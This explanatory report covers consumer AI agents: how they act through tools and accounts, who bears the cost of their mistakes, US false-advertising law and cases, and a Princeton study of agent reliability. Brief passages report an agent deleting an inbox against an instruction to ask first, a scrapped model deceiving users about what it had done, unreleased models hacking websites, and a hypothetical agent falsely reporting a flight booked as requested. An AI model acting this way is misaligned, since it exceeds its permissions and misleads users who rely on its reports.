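# AI agents in everyday tasks: what is promised, how reliable they are, and who pays for their mistakes

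## What an AI agent does and who is involved when it acts

An AI agent is software that takes actions through tools and accounts. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent buys headphones, moves a meeting or clears an inbox, using the person's logins and often their money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an early agent called Operator in January 2025 as a preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's announcement, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), listed mistakes such a product might make, from a typo in an email to a wrong purchase or the permanent deletion of an important document.

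Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI has offered its current personal agents, which it calls dots, on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI says dots can also make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

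There is no agreed line between a chatbot and an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They left the definition of an agent open and used four tests. A product had to run with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, they looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction.

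### The working loop

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that offers the model a menu of actions, called tools, and carries out whichever one the model requests. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the cycle for an agent that controls a screen. For a plane ticket it would run roughly as follows:

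1. The user types the goal, e.g. a refundable flight on a certain date.
2. The program sends the model this goal and the list of tools. Anthropic's set has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point, typing and scrolling.
3. The model replies with a tool call, i.e. a short structured request such as a click at a particular position.
4. The program performs the click and returns the result, usually with a fresh screenshot.
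5. The model processes the new screen and requests the next action. The cycle repeats without any input from the user until the model replies in plain text with no tool call, or until the program reaches a preset limit on rounds.

OpenAI described the same cycle in Operator as perception, reasoning and action. Agents for office work often don't use a screen. Staufer and colleagues found business products that update customer records by connecting directly to the database, and command-line products that edit files and run commands.

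The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions, whether or not it has booked the right ticket. The closing message telling the user that the flight is booked is also generated text, so it can be wrong. Anthropic warns programmers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the result. This should catch a click that missed its button. It will probably help less when the agent books a fare without opening the link to its refund conditions, because the confirmation page will still look like success.

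Programmers also choose where to place a human check. A model can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so a single reply can complete a multistep task. Anthropic therefore advises programmers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to place the check before each action.

A chatbot can make the same mistake about the fare and describe a nonrefundable ticket as refundable. A user who relies on that answer still has to go to the airline's site, where they may notice the conditions, and the mistake costs them nothing until they pay. An agent can make the mistake and buy the ticket in one process, while the user who might have noticed is doing something else. Staufer and colleagues draw a similar contrast, writing that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. Some products combine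 a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that the index examined closely, used one chat window for both questions and actions on websites, so users might not anticipate which requests would have consequences outside the chat.

### What the agent can reach

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends first on what the user has connected to it. Five kinds of access account for most of the risk in consumer and small-business use.

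| Access | What it lets the agent do | A mistake it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Browser session with the user logged in | Almost anything the website allows the user: order, cancel, change settings, spend loyalty points, pay with a saved card | Cancelling the wrong booking |
| Email | Read, send and delete messages; open the login codes and password-reset links that arrive there | Sending a price list to a competitor |
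| Files | Read, edit, move, overwrite and delete documents | Overwriting the only copy of the accounts |
| Payment card | Pay merchants, up to the card's limit or a lower one that the user sets | Buying something the shop will not take back |
| Bank login | See balances and transactions and, where the connection permits, send money | Paying the wrong supplier |

The browser session is the broadest of these and the hardest to restrict. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives every dot a browser on a cloud computer, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. An agent that can log in to an airline account can generally pay with any card saved there, and the limits of a separate wallet do not apply to that card.

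Companies now offer narrower arrangements for card payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a wallet in which the agent never receives the card details and the user must pass a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with, for example, a fingerprint, though the aim is to give agents more control eventually. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes an earlier plan with Visa, in which the card credential works for only one agent and the user can set spending caps, restrict the merchants and choose the amount above which the agent must ask. With PayBox, a product of the payments company MoonPay, the user puts in money from a bank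 account or in cryptocurrency, and the agent spends it, on flights among other things, as Fortune (2026) reported. This should at least limit the loss to the balance in PayBox.

Bank access varies just as much. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature that connects to a user's accounts but cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. OpenAI adds that these limits do not cover separate third-party apps. A user who connects a bank account may therefore be granting permission only to view the balance or also to move the money, and needs to know which.

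### The parties

The developer is the company that makes the underlying model or the agent product, and these are often different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of the errors a small firm's shopping agent makes may therefore come from a model the firm did not build and cannot inspect.

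A deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own service, such as an airline with a booking assistant. Its choices can matter as much as the developer's. Breeze, a set of agents from the business-software company HubSpot, requires a person's approval for actions by default, but the deployer can configure this, and agents that start on an automatic trigger can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues call the outcome a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. A personal assistant such as a dot usually has no deployer, because the developer deals with the user directly.

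The user is the person or small business that delegates the task. A bakery is a user when its owner has an agent order flour, and a deployer when it lets an agent answer customers.

A purchase also involves the merchant or website, which has its own terms and may not accept agents at all. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines said it was banning agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The airline was also concerned about unintended purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which summarises the CBS story. Merchants can enforce a ban only if they can recognise agents, and often they cannot. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined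 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

The bank or card issuer holds the user's account, releases the money and receives the complaint if the user disputes the charge. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer to the merchant's side. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves existing card protections "for eligible disputes", which leaves open whether a dispute over an agent's mistake is eligible.

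An agent can also harm people who never chose to deal with it, such as a client whose contract it sends to the wrong address or a colleague whose shared folder it deletes. These people usually have no agreement with the developer, so its terms of service do not ordinarily bind them.

Companies have an interest in how others describe these roles. OpenAI launched a checkout feature in 2025 and has since dropped it. At the launch, it said that merchants handled orders, payments and fulfilment, while ChatGPT acted as the user's AI agent and passed information along like a digital personal shopper, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. In this description, the developer supplies a messenger, and the purchase is between the user and the merchant. The comparison leaves out that a customer can ask a human shopper who buys the wrong thing to put it right.

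### Four terms from liability law

Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Here the word always means the software, which is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and no court can usefully order it to pay. Any loss it causes falls on a person or company, and four terms recur in disputes over which one.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A user who accuses a developer of negligence has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, such as making the agent check the fare conditions before paying. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. The user then doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but must still connect the loss to the product.

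Pure economic loss, such as the price of a useless ticket, is lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. In negligence cases, courts in many countries are more reluctant to award compensation for it than for injury or property damage.

A limitation clause is a contract term that caps or excludes what one side can recover from the other. For instance, a subscription agreement might cap the developer's liability at the fees the user paid over the past year, which for a cheap plan could be less than the price of one flight.

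### The $640 flight

Suppose a user tells a personal agent to book a refundable flight. The agent finds a suitable departure but selects a non-refundable fare, pays $640 with the user's card, and reports that it has booked the flight as requested. When the user later has to cancel the trip and asks for a refund, the airline refuses, citing the fare conditions.

No thief is involved, and the airline sold the ticket that its site described. If the user had travelled, the mistake might have cost nothing, and perhaps nobody would ever have noticed it. The false report also does harm, because airlines often let a buyer cancel within a day of booking, and a user who has been told that the task succeeded has no reason to check the ticket in that time.

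A purchase check like the one in ChatGPT Wallet might not have stopped this. The user sees the items, the total and the card, but an accurate entry for a $640 flight can still omit the one condition that mattered. Whether the condition appears depends on what the agent and the merchant send to that screen. The example deliberately leaves open whether the user approved such a screen or the agent paid with a card saved in the airline account, since the answer may affect who has to pay.

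Several parties could end up bearing the $640:

- the user, who has paid for a ticket that is now worthless;
- the airline, if it refunds a fare that its own terms allow it to keep, or if the card issuer reverses the payment;
- the card issuer, if it credits the user's account and cannot recover the sum from the airline's side;
- the developer, or two developers if one company built the product on another's model;
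- a deployer, in the variant where the agent belongs to a travel site or to the airline itself.

They could also split the sum, and an insurer might stand behind any of them.

The example raises two questions. The first is whether agents reliably do what companies promise. Early accounts conflict. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, contrasted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote of waking to find eight hours of work done and travel booked, with a safety researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her inbox despite an instruction to ask first. Measurements suggest some gap between promise and performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, reported that accuracy, the share of tasks that agents complete correctly, had risen much faster than reliability, which covers how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely they perform. The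 second question is who pays under the present rules of contract, payment and liability when an agent's mistake costs someone $640, and what rules would divide that cost better.

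## What sellers promise and when a promise is unlawful

Developers' claims about agents range from slogans to exact statements about a feature. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026) calls dots "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), tells readers that they will feel the real value when a dot delivers work before they think of asking for it, finished as if they had done it themselves. In December, OpenAI listed everyday tasks that "your dot will" do: catch an unexpected rise in the internet bill and look for a better deal, watch websites for apartments that fit a budget, and spot a scheduling conflict among volunteers and help rearrange their shifts.

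Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Nobody can test a promise of "everything". A tester could check the claim about bills by giving a dot a hundred bills, some with unexpected increases, and counting how many of the increases it catches. A single purchase without a security check would disprove OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT Wallet requires one for every purchase.

The qualifications often appear where a buyer may not look. OpenAI says the wallet helps people complete purchases, and explains further down the same announcement that websites must avoid blocking agents by accident and that shops' payment systems must recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate. OpenAI published its plainest list of possible mistakes, which includes wrong purchases and deleted documents, when it released Operator in January 2025. Anthropic warns in a guide for programmers that Claude sometimes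 assumes an action worked. Someone who buys another firm's shopping agent built on Claude has little reason to read that guide.

The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its makers and users intend. That claim is relevant to the false report in the $640 example, but it only compares GPT-6 Astra with the scrapped model and doesn't tell a buyer how often GPT-6 Astra misreports its own work.

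Developers also have different reasons to encourage purchases. Meta's consumer agent, Muse, is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta might keep its cut even when a purchase was a mistake, depending on how it handles refunds.

### Praise from users and reviewers

Some of the most enthusiastic descriptions of agents, such as Peter Diamandis's account of waking to find travel booked, come from people who don't sell them. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, became popular in early 2026 largely through users' posts about what it had done for them. Casey Newton of Platformer tried dots before their launch and was more impressed by them than by other agents. Newton's dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with another appointment, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance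 broker's form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

This is better evidence than a slogan because Newton describes particular tasks on real accounts. But the tasks were few, the testing was what Newton called limited, and a reviewer can correct a draft before it does harm. Newton also warned that giving an agent access to messages, email and banking information can go badly in many ways. People are probably more likely to write about an agent that did something remarkable than about one that did little, so popular posts cannot show how often agents succeed.

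An independent reviewer's honest opinion is not the developer's advertising, but a developer who quotes it in an advertisement may become legally responsible for the impression it gives.

### How an accurate claim can mislead

Suppose an agent books the right ticket in 60% of attempts. If its developer films five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The developer can then publish a genuine recording of a success, which a viewer may reasonably take as typical.

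A score can create the same impression. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for this agent pass@5 is about 99%. That figure is useful when a user can discard failed attempts without losing anything, as with five drafts of a slide. For the $640 flight, the relevant figure is the 60% chance that a single attempt succeeds, because a user can't sensibly have an agent buy five non-refundable tickets and keep the best one.

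A high score may also come from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that only loosely resembles the advertised use. An agent that does well in a mock shop may fail in a real one that requires a login code or blocks automated visitors. The claim that an agent "can" request refunds is true if it has done so once, but someone deciding whether to subscribe probably wants to know whether it will request theirs. OpenAI's list of everyday tasks uses the word "will".

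### The advertised uses and the test with 31 people

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, directly compared the marketing of AI agents with their use. They first searched the web and directories such as Product Hunt and collected 102 products that sellers marketed to general users as AI agents. They recorded what the marketing claimed, whether or not the product could do it. Some of the products may not have been agents in the usual sense. The sample was broad but did not include every such product.

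Two of the researchers sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping categories. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, as Salesforce's Agentforce and an Expedia trip-matching agent do. Creation means making structured products such as slide decks and websites. Insight means providing research, analysis and recommendations, as Perplexity Deep Research does. Orchestration carries the most direct financial risk, because the agent changes things outside the conversation.

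The researchers then chose one task per category and watched 31 people attempt the tasks with Operator or with Manus, a general-purpose agent that can control a browser and files. Both were 2025 products, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and work out how best to spend $2,000 on one's own development. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and thought aloud while working, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

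Participants generally completed the tasks with reasonable success and liked the products. One said Manus or Operator was worth it "in every sense of the word", and another thought the slides would have taken weeks to make by hand. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is roughly average.

| Task | Operator, mean score | Manus, mean score |
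|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score comes from only 9 to 13 people. Manus's advantage in slide making (p = 0.012) is the most convincing difference. Operator's lead in holiday planning (p = 0.043) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, and the gap on the spending task could easily be due to chance.

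Despite these scores, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and some users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their own security settings or their own ignorance. Shome and colleagues grouped the difficulties under five headings:

- **Wrong expectations.** Users did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give, so the first instruction felt like a gamble. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was handing the job back.
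- **Trust taken for granted.** Some users did not want to hand over a Google password. One complained that the agent planned a hotel stay without asking whether they wanted one bed or two.
- **A single style of working together.** Some wanted to shape every slide and others wanted a finished deck, but the agents tended to run ahead. Users asked for a pause or stop button.
- **Too much to read and to specify.** Long activity logs buried the important steps. People also found it hard to put into words how they choose a flight, with its trade-offs between stops, times and frequent-flyer miles.
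- **Poor self-assessment.** Operator went round in circles on websites it couldn't control, and Manus invented courses that did not exist.

The completed tasks don't establish a success rate, because the researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and feasible. They also did not compare the agents with people working unaided. The participants were all in the US and relatively young, and first-time users may have been responding partly to novelty. The tasks called for an itinerary, slides and a spending plan, so we can learn little from the study about purchases that go wrong.

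It does show that satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the result. Participants gave Operator's holiday plans a mean score of 88.8, but the session was too short for anyone to discover a problem with the trip. A user who had just received the non-refundable ticket might have rated the agent as highly. Newer agents have probably overcome some of the failures, such as the frozen slide editors. Shome and colleagues expect better models and more experienced users to help, but argue that people will still need ways to oversee an agent, intervene and recover from its errors.

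### When a claim is deceptive under US law

Disappointment alone does not make an advertisement unlawful. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, now known as the *Policy Statement on Deception*. It has three parts:

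1. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. For advertising aimed at a particular group, such as small-business owners, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.
3. The point must be material, i.e. likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

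The reasonable-consumer standard protects sellers from far-fetched readings of their claims. For example, the FTC says a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A developer whose advertisement shows an agent booking a refundable flight could therefore face an argument about what the advertisement implied, even though the booking was real.

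Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. "Built to handle everything" is probably puffery on its own, since nobody would take it literally. However, when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase lent credibility to the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims. A slogan above a list of specific errands might similarly strengthen the impression that an agent performs them dependably. By contrast, the claim that every purchase gets a security check is a statement of fact, which is either true or false.

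In the 1983 statement, the FTC says that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may only glance at the headline. It adds that fine print and routine disclaimers may also be insufficient. A general notice that an agent can make mistakes would contribute to the overall impression, but it might not correct a specific promise that the agent checks refund conditions. A notice beside the payment button stating that the agent does not check them would be much clearer.

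The FTC is more cautious about suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. An agent subscription is somewhat similar, since a disappointed user can cancel the next month. However, if an agent chooses the wrong fare in one in fifty bookings and reports success each time, most users won't notice before it costs them money, so the threat of cancellation gives the developer only a weak reason to be candid about that error rate.

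Under its substantiation policy, the FTC (1984) also requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, even if the advertisement only implies the claim. An advertiser that refers to tests must have at least those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of producing evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Evidence gathered later does not excuse an advertiser that had none when it made the claim, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue.

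For a booking agent, this probably favours a fairly demanding standard, because a false claim can cost a user hundreds of dollars and a developer can run hundreds of bookings in test accounts and count the errors. A benchmark of unrelated office tasks would be weak support for a claim about travel, and last year's tests might be too if the developer has since replaced the underlying model. However, the policy sets no minimum success rate, and a developer could argue that "books flights" means only that the product has that function.

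### Air AI

The case against Air AI, which sold its products to small businesses, shows what the FTC can do about false claims and how little money customers may get back. In its August 2025 complaint, the FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff. The company sold it with coaching, support services and licences to resell them, and told customers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. It also promised refunds, typically to customers who did not make two or three times their investment within a set period. According to the FTC, the company rarely paid those refunds, and some customers lost as much as $250,000.

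The two sides settled in March 2026. The FTC announced a proposed order with an $18 million judgment, but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators would pay $50,000 for consumer relief, less than 0.3% of the judgment and a fifth of what the worst-hit customers had lost. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. It takes effect only when a judge signs it, and the FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

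The Air AI case is an imperfect guide to claims about personal agents. The FTC alleged that the company misrepresented how well its services performed, but the complaint mainly concerned earnings and refunds. The case also settled, so no court decided how well "conversational AI" must work before a company may sell it as a replacement for staff. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that another FTC case, against a business called Growth Cave, produced judgments of about $48.6 million, partly suspended for the same reason. The site sensibly concludes that "AI does it for you" is a claim about performance, and that the software has to match it.

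### Apple's advertised Siri

In June 2024 Apple presented a smarter version of Siri, its voice assistant, that was supposed to use personal information and act inside apps. It advertised these features when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025, after the advertisements had run for months, Apple delayed the features and withdrew the advertisements (Gioino, 2026, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver*). Buyers brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, for false advertising and unfair competition. They alleged that Apple had promoted capabilities that did not exist and would not for at least two years. The advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, had also concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to an AFP report on CTV News.

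Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the buyers' lawyers asked the court on 5 May 2026 for preliminary approval of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Agrees to $250 Million Deal Ending AI Feature False Ad Row* (2026). The settlement covers every iPhone 16 model and some iPhone 15 models bought between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. It pays $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim.

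Reports differ on when the judge approved the deal. Gioino wrote on 8 May that it already had preliminary approval, while Miller (2026), in *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*, reported a judge's approval on 24 July. The July decision may well have been preliminary too, because courts normally give final approval only after buyers have had a chance to object. Buyers can claim until 21 December 2026 (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026).

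The buyers had an unusually simple argument because the advertised features were missing. A user whose agent books most flights correctly would have to show that the advertising implied a higher standard than the product met. The payment compensates people for a phone that lacked a promised feature, not for the cost of an assistant's mistake, such as a useless airline ticket. To recover that cost, a user would need to link the loss to the advertisement, usually under state consumer law or contract, since individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

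### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, over potential consumer protection violations. The investigation began in summer 2026, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed in mid-October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Most details of the subpoenas come from an unnamed source quoted in Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

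On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, unnamed individuals at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

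The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The agency has not said which advertisements interest it, or whether they concern agents that shop and book for people. The incidents that prompted the demands involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not everyday mistakes such as a wrong airfare. The FTC uses subpoenas of this kind to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and it had announced no finding of deception against either company when it confirmed the demands. It may not give details soon, because it said in its 1984 policy that it would rarely make public its investigations into the evidence behind advertising before they were complete.

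## How reliability is measured, and how far it trails accuracy

An agent's performance is usually reported as accuracy, which is how often it completes a task correctly, such as booking the right flight. This average doesn't show which tasks fail or whether they fail every time, and users need to know both before deciding which tasks to give the agent.

### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same ten errands many times. A always completes the same eight and always fails the other two. B has an 80% chance of completing any given errand on each attempt. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

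Pass@k can flatter an agent because one success in k attempts is enough. Its stricter counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. With five attempts, averaged over the ten errands, the two agents look very different:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 |

A's scores stay at 0.80 because repeating an errand never changes its result. A is the safer agent to delegate to, provided users know which two errands it fails, because they can do those two themselves and hand over the other eight. B has a one-in-five chance of failing on any errand, so users can't avoid the risk by choosing which errands to delegate, and a run of good weeks doesn't lower the risk in the next one.

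The advantage depends on that knowledge. A user who hands over all ten errands without it will see two failures on average from either agent, and may learn that A misreads fare conditions only after losing $640. B is better when failed attempts do no harm, as when a user asks for five drafts of an invitation and needs only one good one, because A might fail at all five.

Pass^k also matters for standing instructions. If an agent places a weekly grocery order correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of a full year without a mistake is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

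### Errors over many steps

The same multiplication applies within a single task. Booking a trip might take an agent 20 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, it completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

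This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, which they often don't. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong on one website in twenty and every step right on the others. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of its tasks instead of 36%. Clustered errors raise the success rate but make the remaining failures worse. An agent that misreads the month at the start may search, compare and pay using the wrong dates.

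Agents can also notice and repair errors. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors in time, only 0.5% of steps end badly, and it completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time. An agent can correct a mistyped date afterward, but it can avoid a mistaken non-refundable payment only by reading the fare conditions before it pays.

A second agent that checks the first may not offer the same benefit if both are built on the same model. If each misses 5% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. If both misread a fare table, for example, the second is unlikely to catch the first's mistake.

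### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton University, measured such differences in actual agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They published the final version at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They took their four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators require more than good average performance. They define safety only as how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does.

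They ran the agents on two benchmarks. One of them, GAIA, is a set of questions that people answer correctly more than 90% of the time, but an agent has to browse the web, read files or run code to answer them. The Princeton group used 165 of these questions, at three levels of difficulty ranging from one or two steps to six or more. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, apart from formatting.

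τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline customer, looks up bookings and can change flights or issue refunds under a set of written policies. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends in the correct state, so a polite conversation followed by the wrong refund counts as a failure. The original airline test had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version lists incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26.

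They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The protocol had several parts:

1. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero.
2. They had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of ordinary messages.
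3. They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools.
4. They changed formats without changing the content, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a database field.
5. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o also read records of the attempts and judged whether the agent had broken rules and how serious any errors were.

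The fault test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for about 10% of faulty calls, so about 2% of all calls would end in a lasting fault.

### Twelve metrics

The study divides the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. Its τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

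| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| | Mix of actions | The agent uses the same kinds of action each time | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| | Order of actions | It performs them in the same order | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| | Resources | Attempts take similar amounts of time and money | 0.84 | 0.61 |
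| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when the request is paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher after successes than after failures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
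| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, attempt by attempt | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few attempts break a rule | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Violations, when they happen, are minor | 0.40 | 0.50 |

**Outcome consistency** starts from the success rate p that an agent achieves on one task over several runs. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives

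1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²,

and the metric is the average of this quantity over all tasks. For agent A, p is 1 on eight errands and 0 on two, so every errand scores 1 and A's outcome consistency is 1.0. For B, p is 0.8 everywhere and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Over only five runs, B's measured score would average about 0.49, since luck makes some errands look more consistent than they are.

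The formula for outcome consistency gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that 2024 model. The model was consistent mainly because it kept failing, so its consistency score means little without its accuracy.

**Calibration** compares what an agent says about its chances with what happens. The researchers sort attempts into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, average the gaps in proportion to group size, and subtract the result from one:

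calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of attempts in group b and N is the total. An agent that claims 90% confidence and succeeds 55% of the time in that group is badly overconfident there.

**Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 means the agent rates every success above every failure, while 0.5 means its ratings distinguish the two no better than chance.

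An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every booking and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but the user cannot tell from its ratings which ticket to check. Another agent might report 95% after every success and 90% after every failure. It is overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could find every mistake by checking only the bookings rated 90%. For the $640 ticket, discrimination is probably more useful. The Brier score rewards both, and is calculated here as one minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

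The agents in this study rated themselves after finishing. A low rating could prompt a user to cancel a ticket within the airline's free cancellation period, but it would come too late for an irreversible purchase, so a shopping agent would need to rate itself before it pays.

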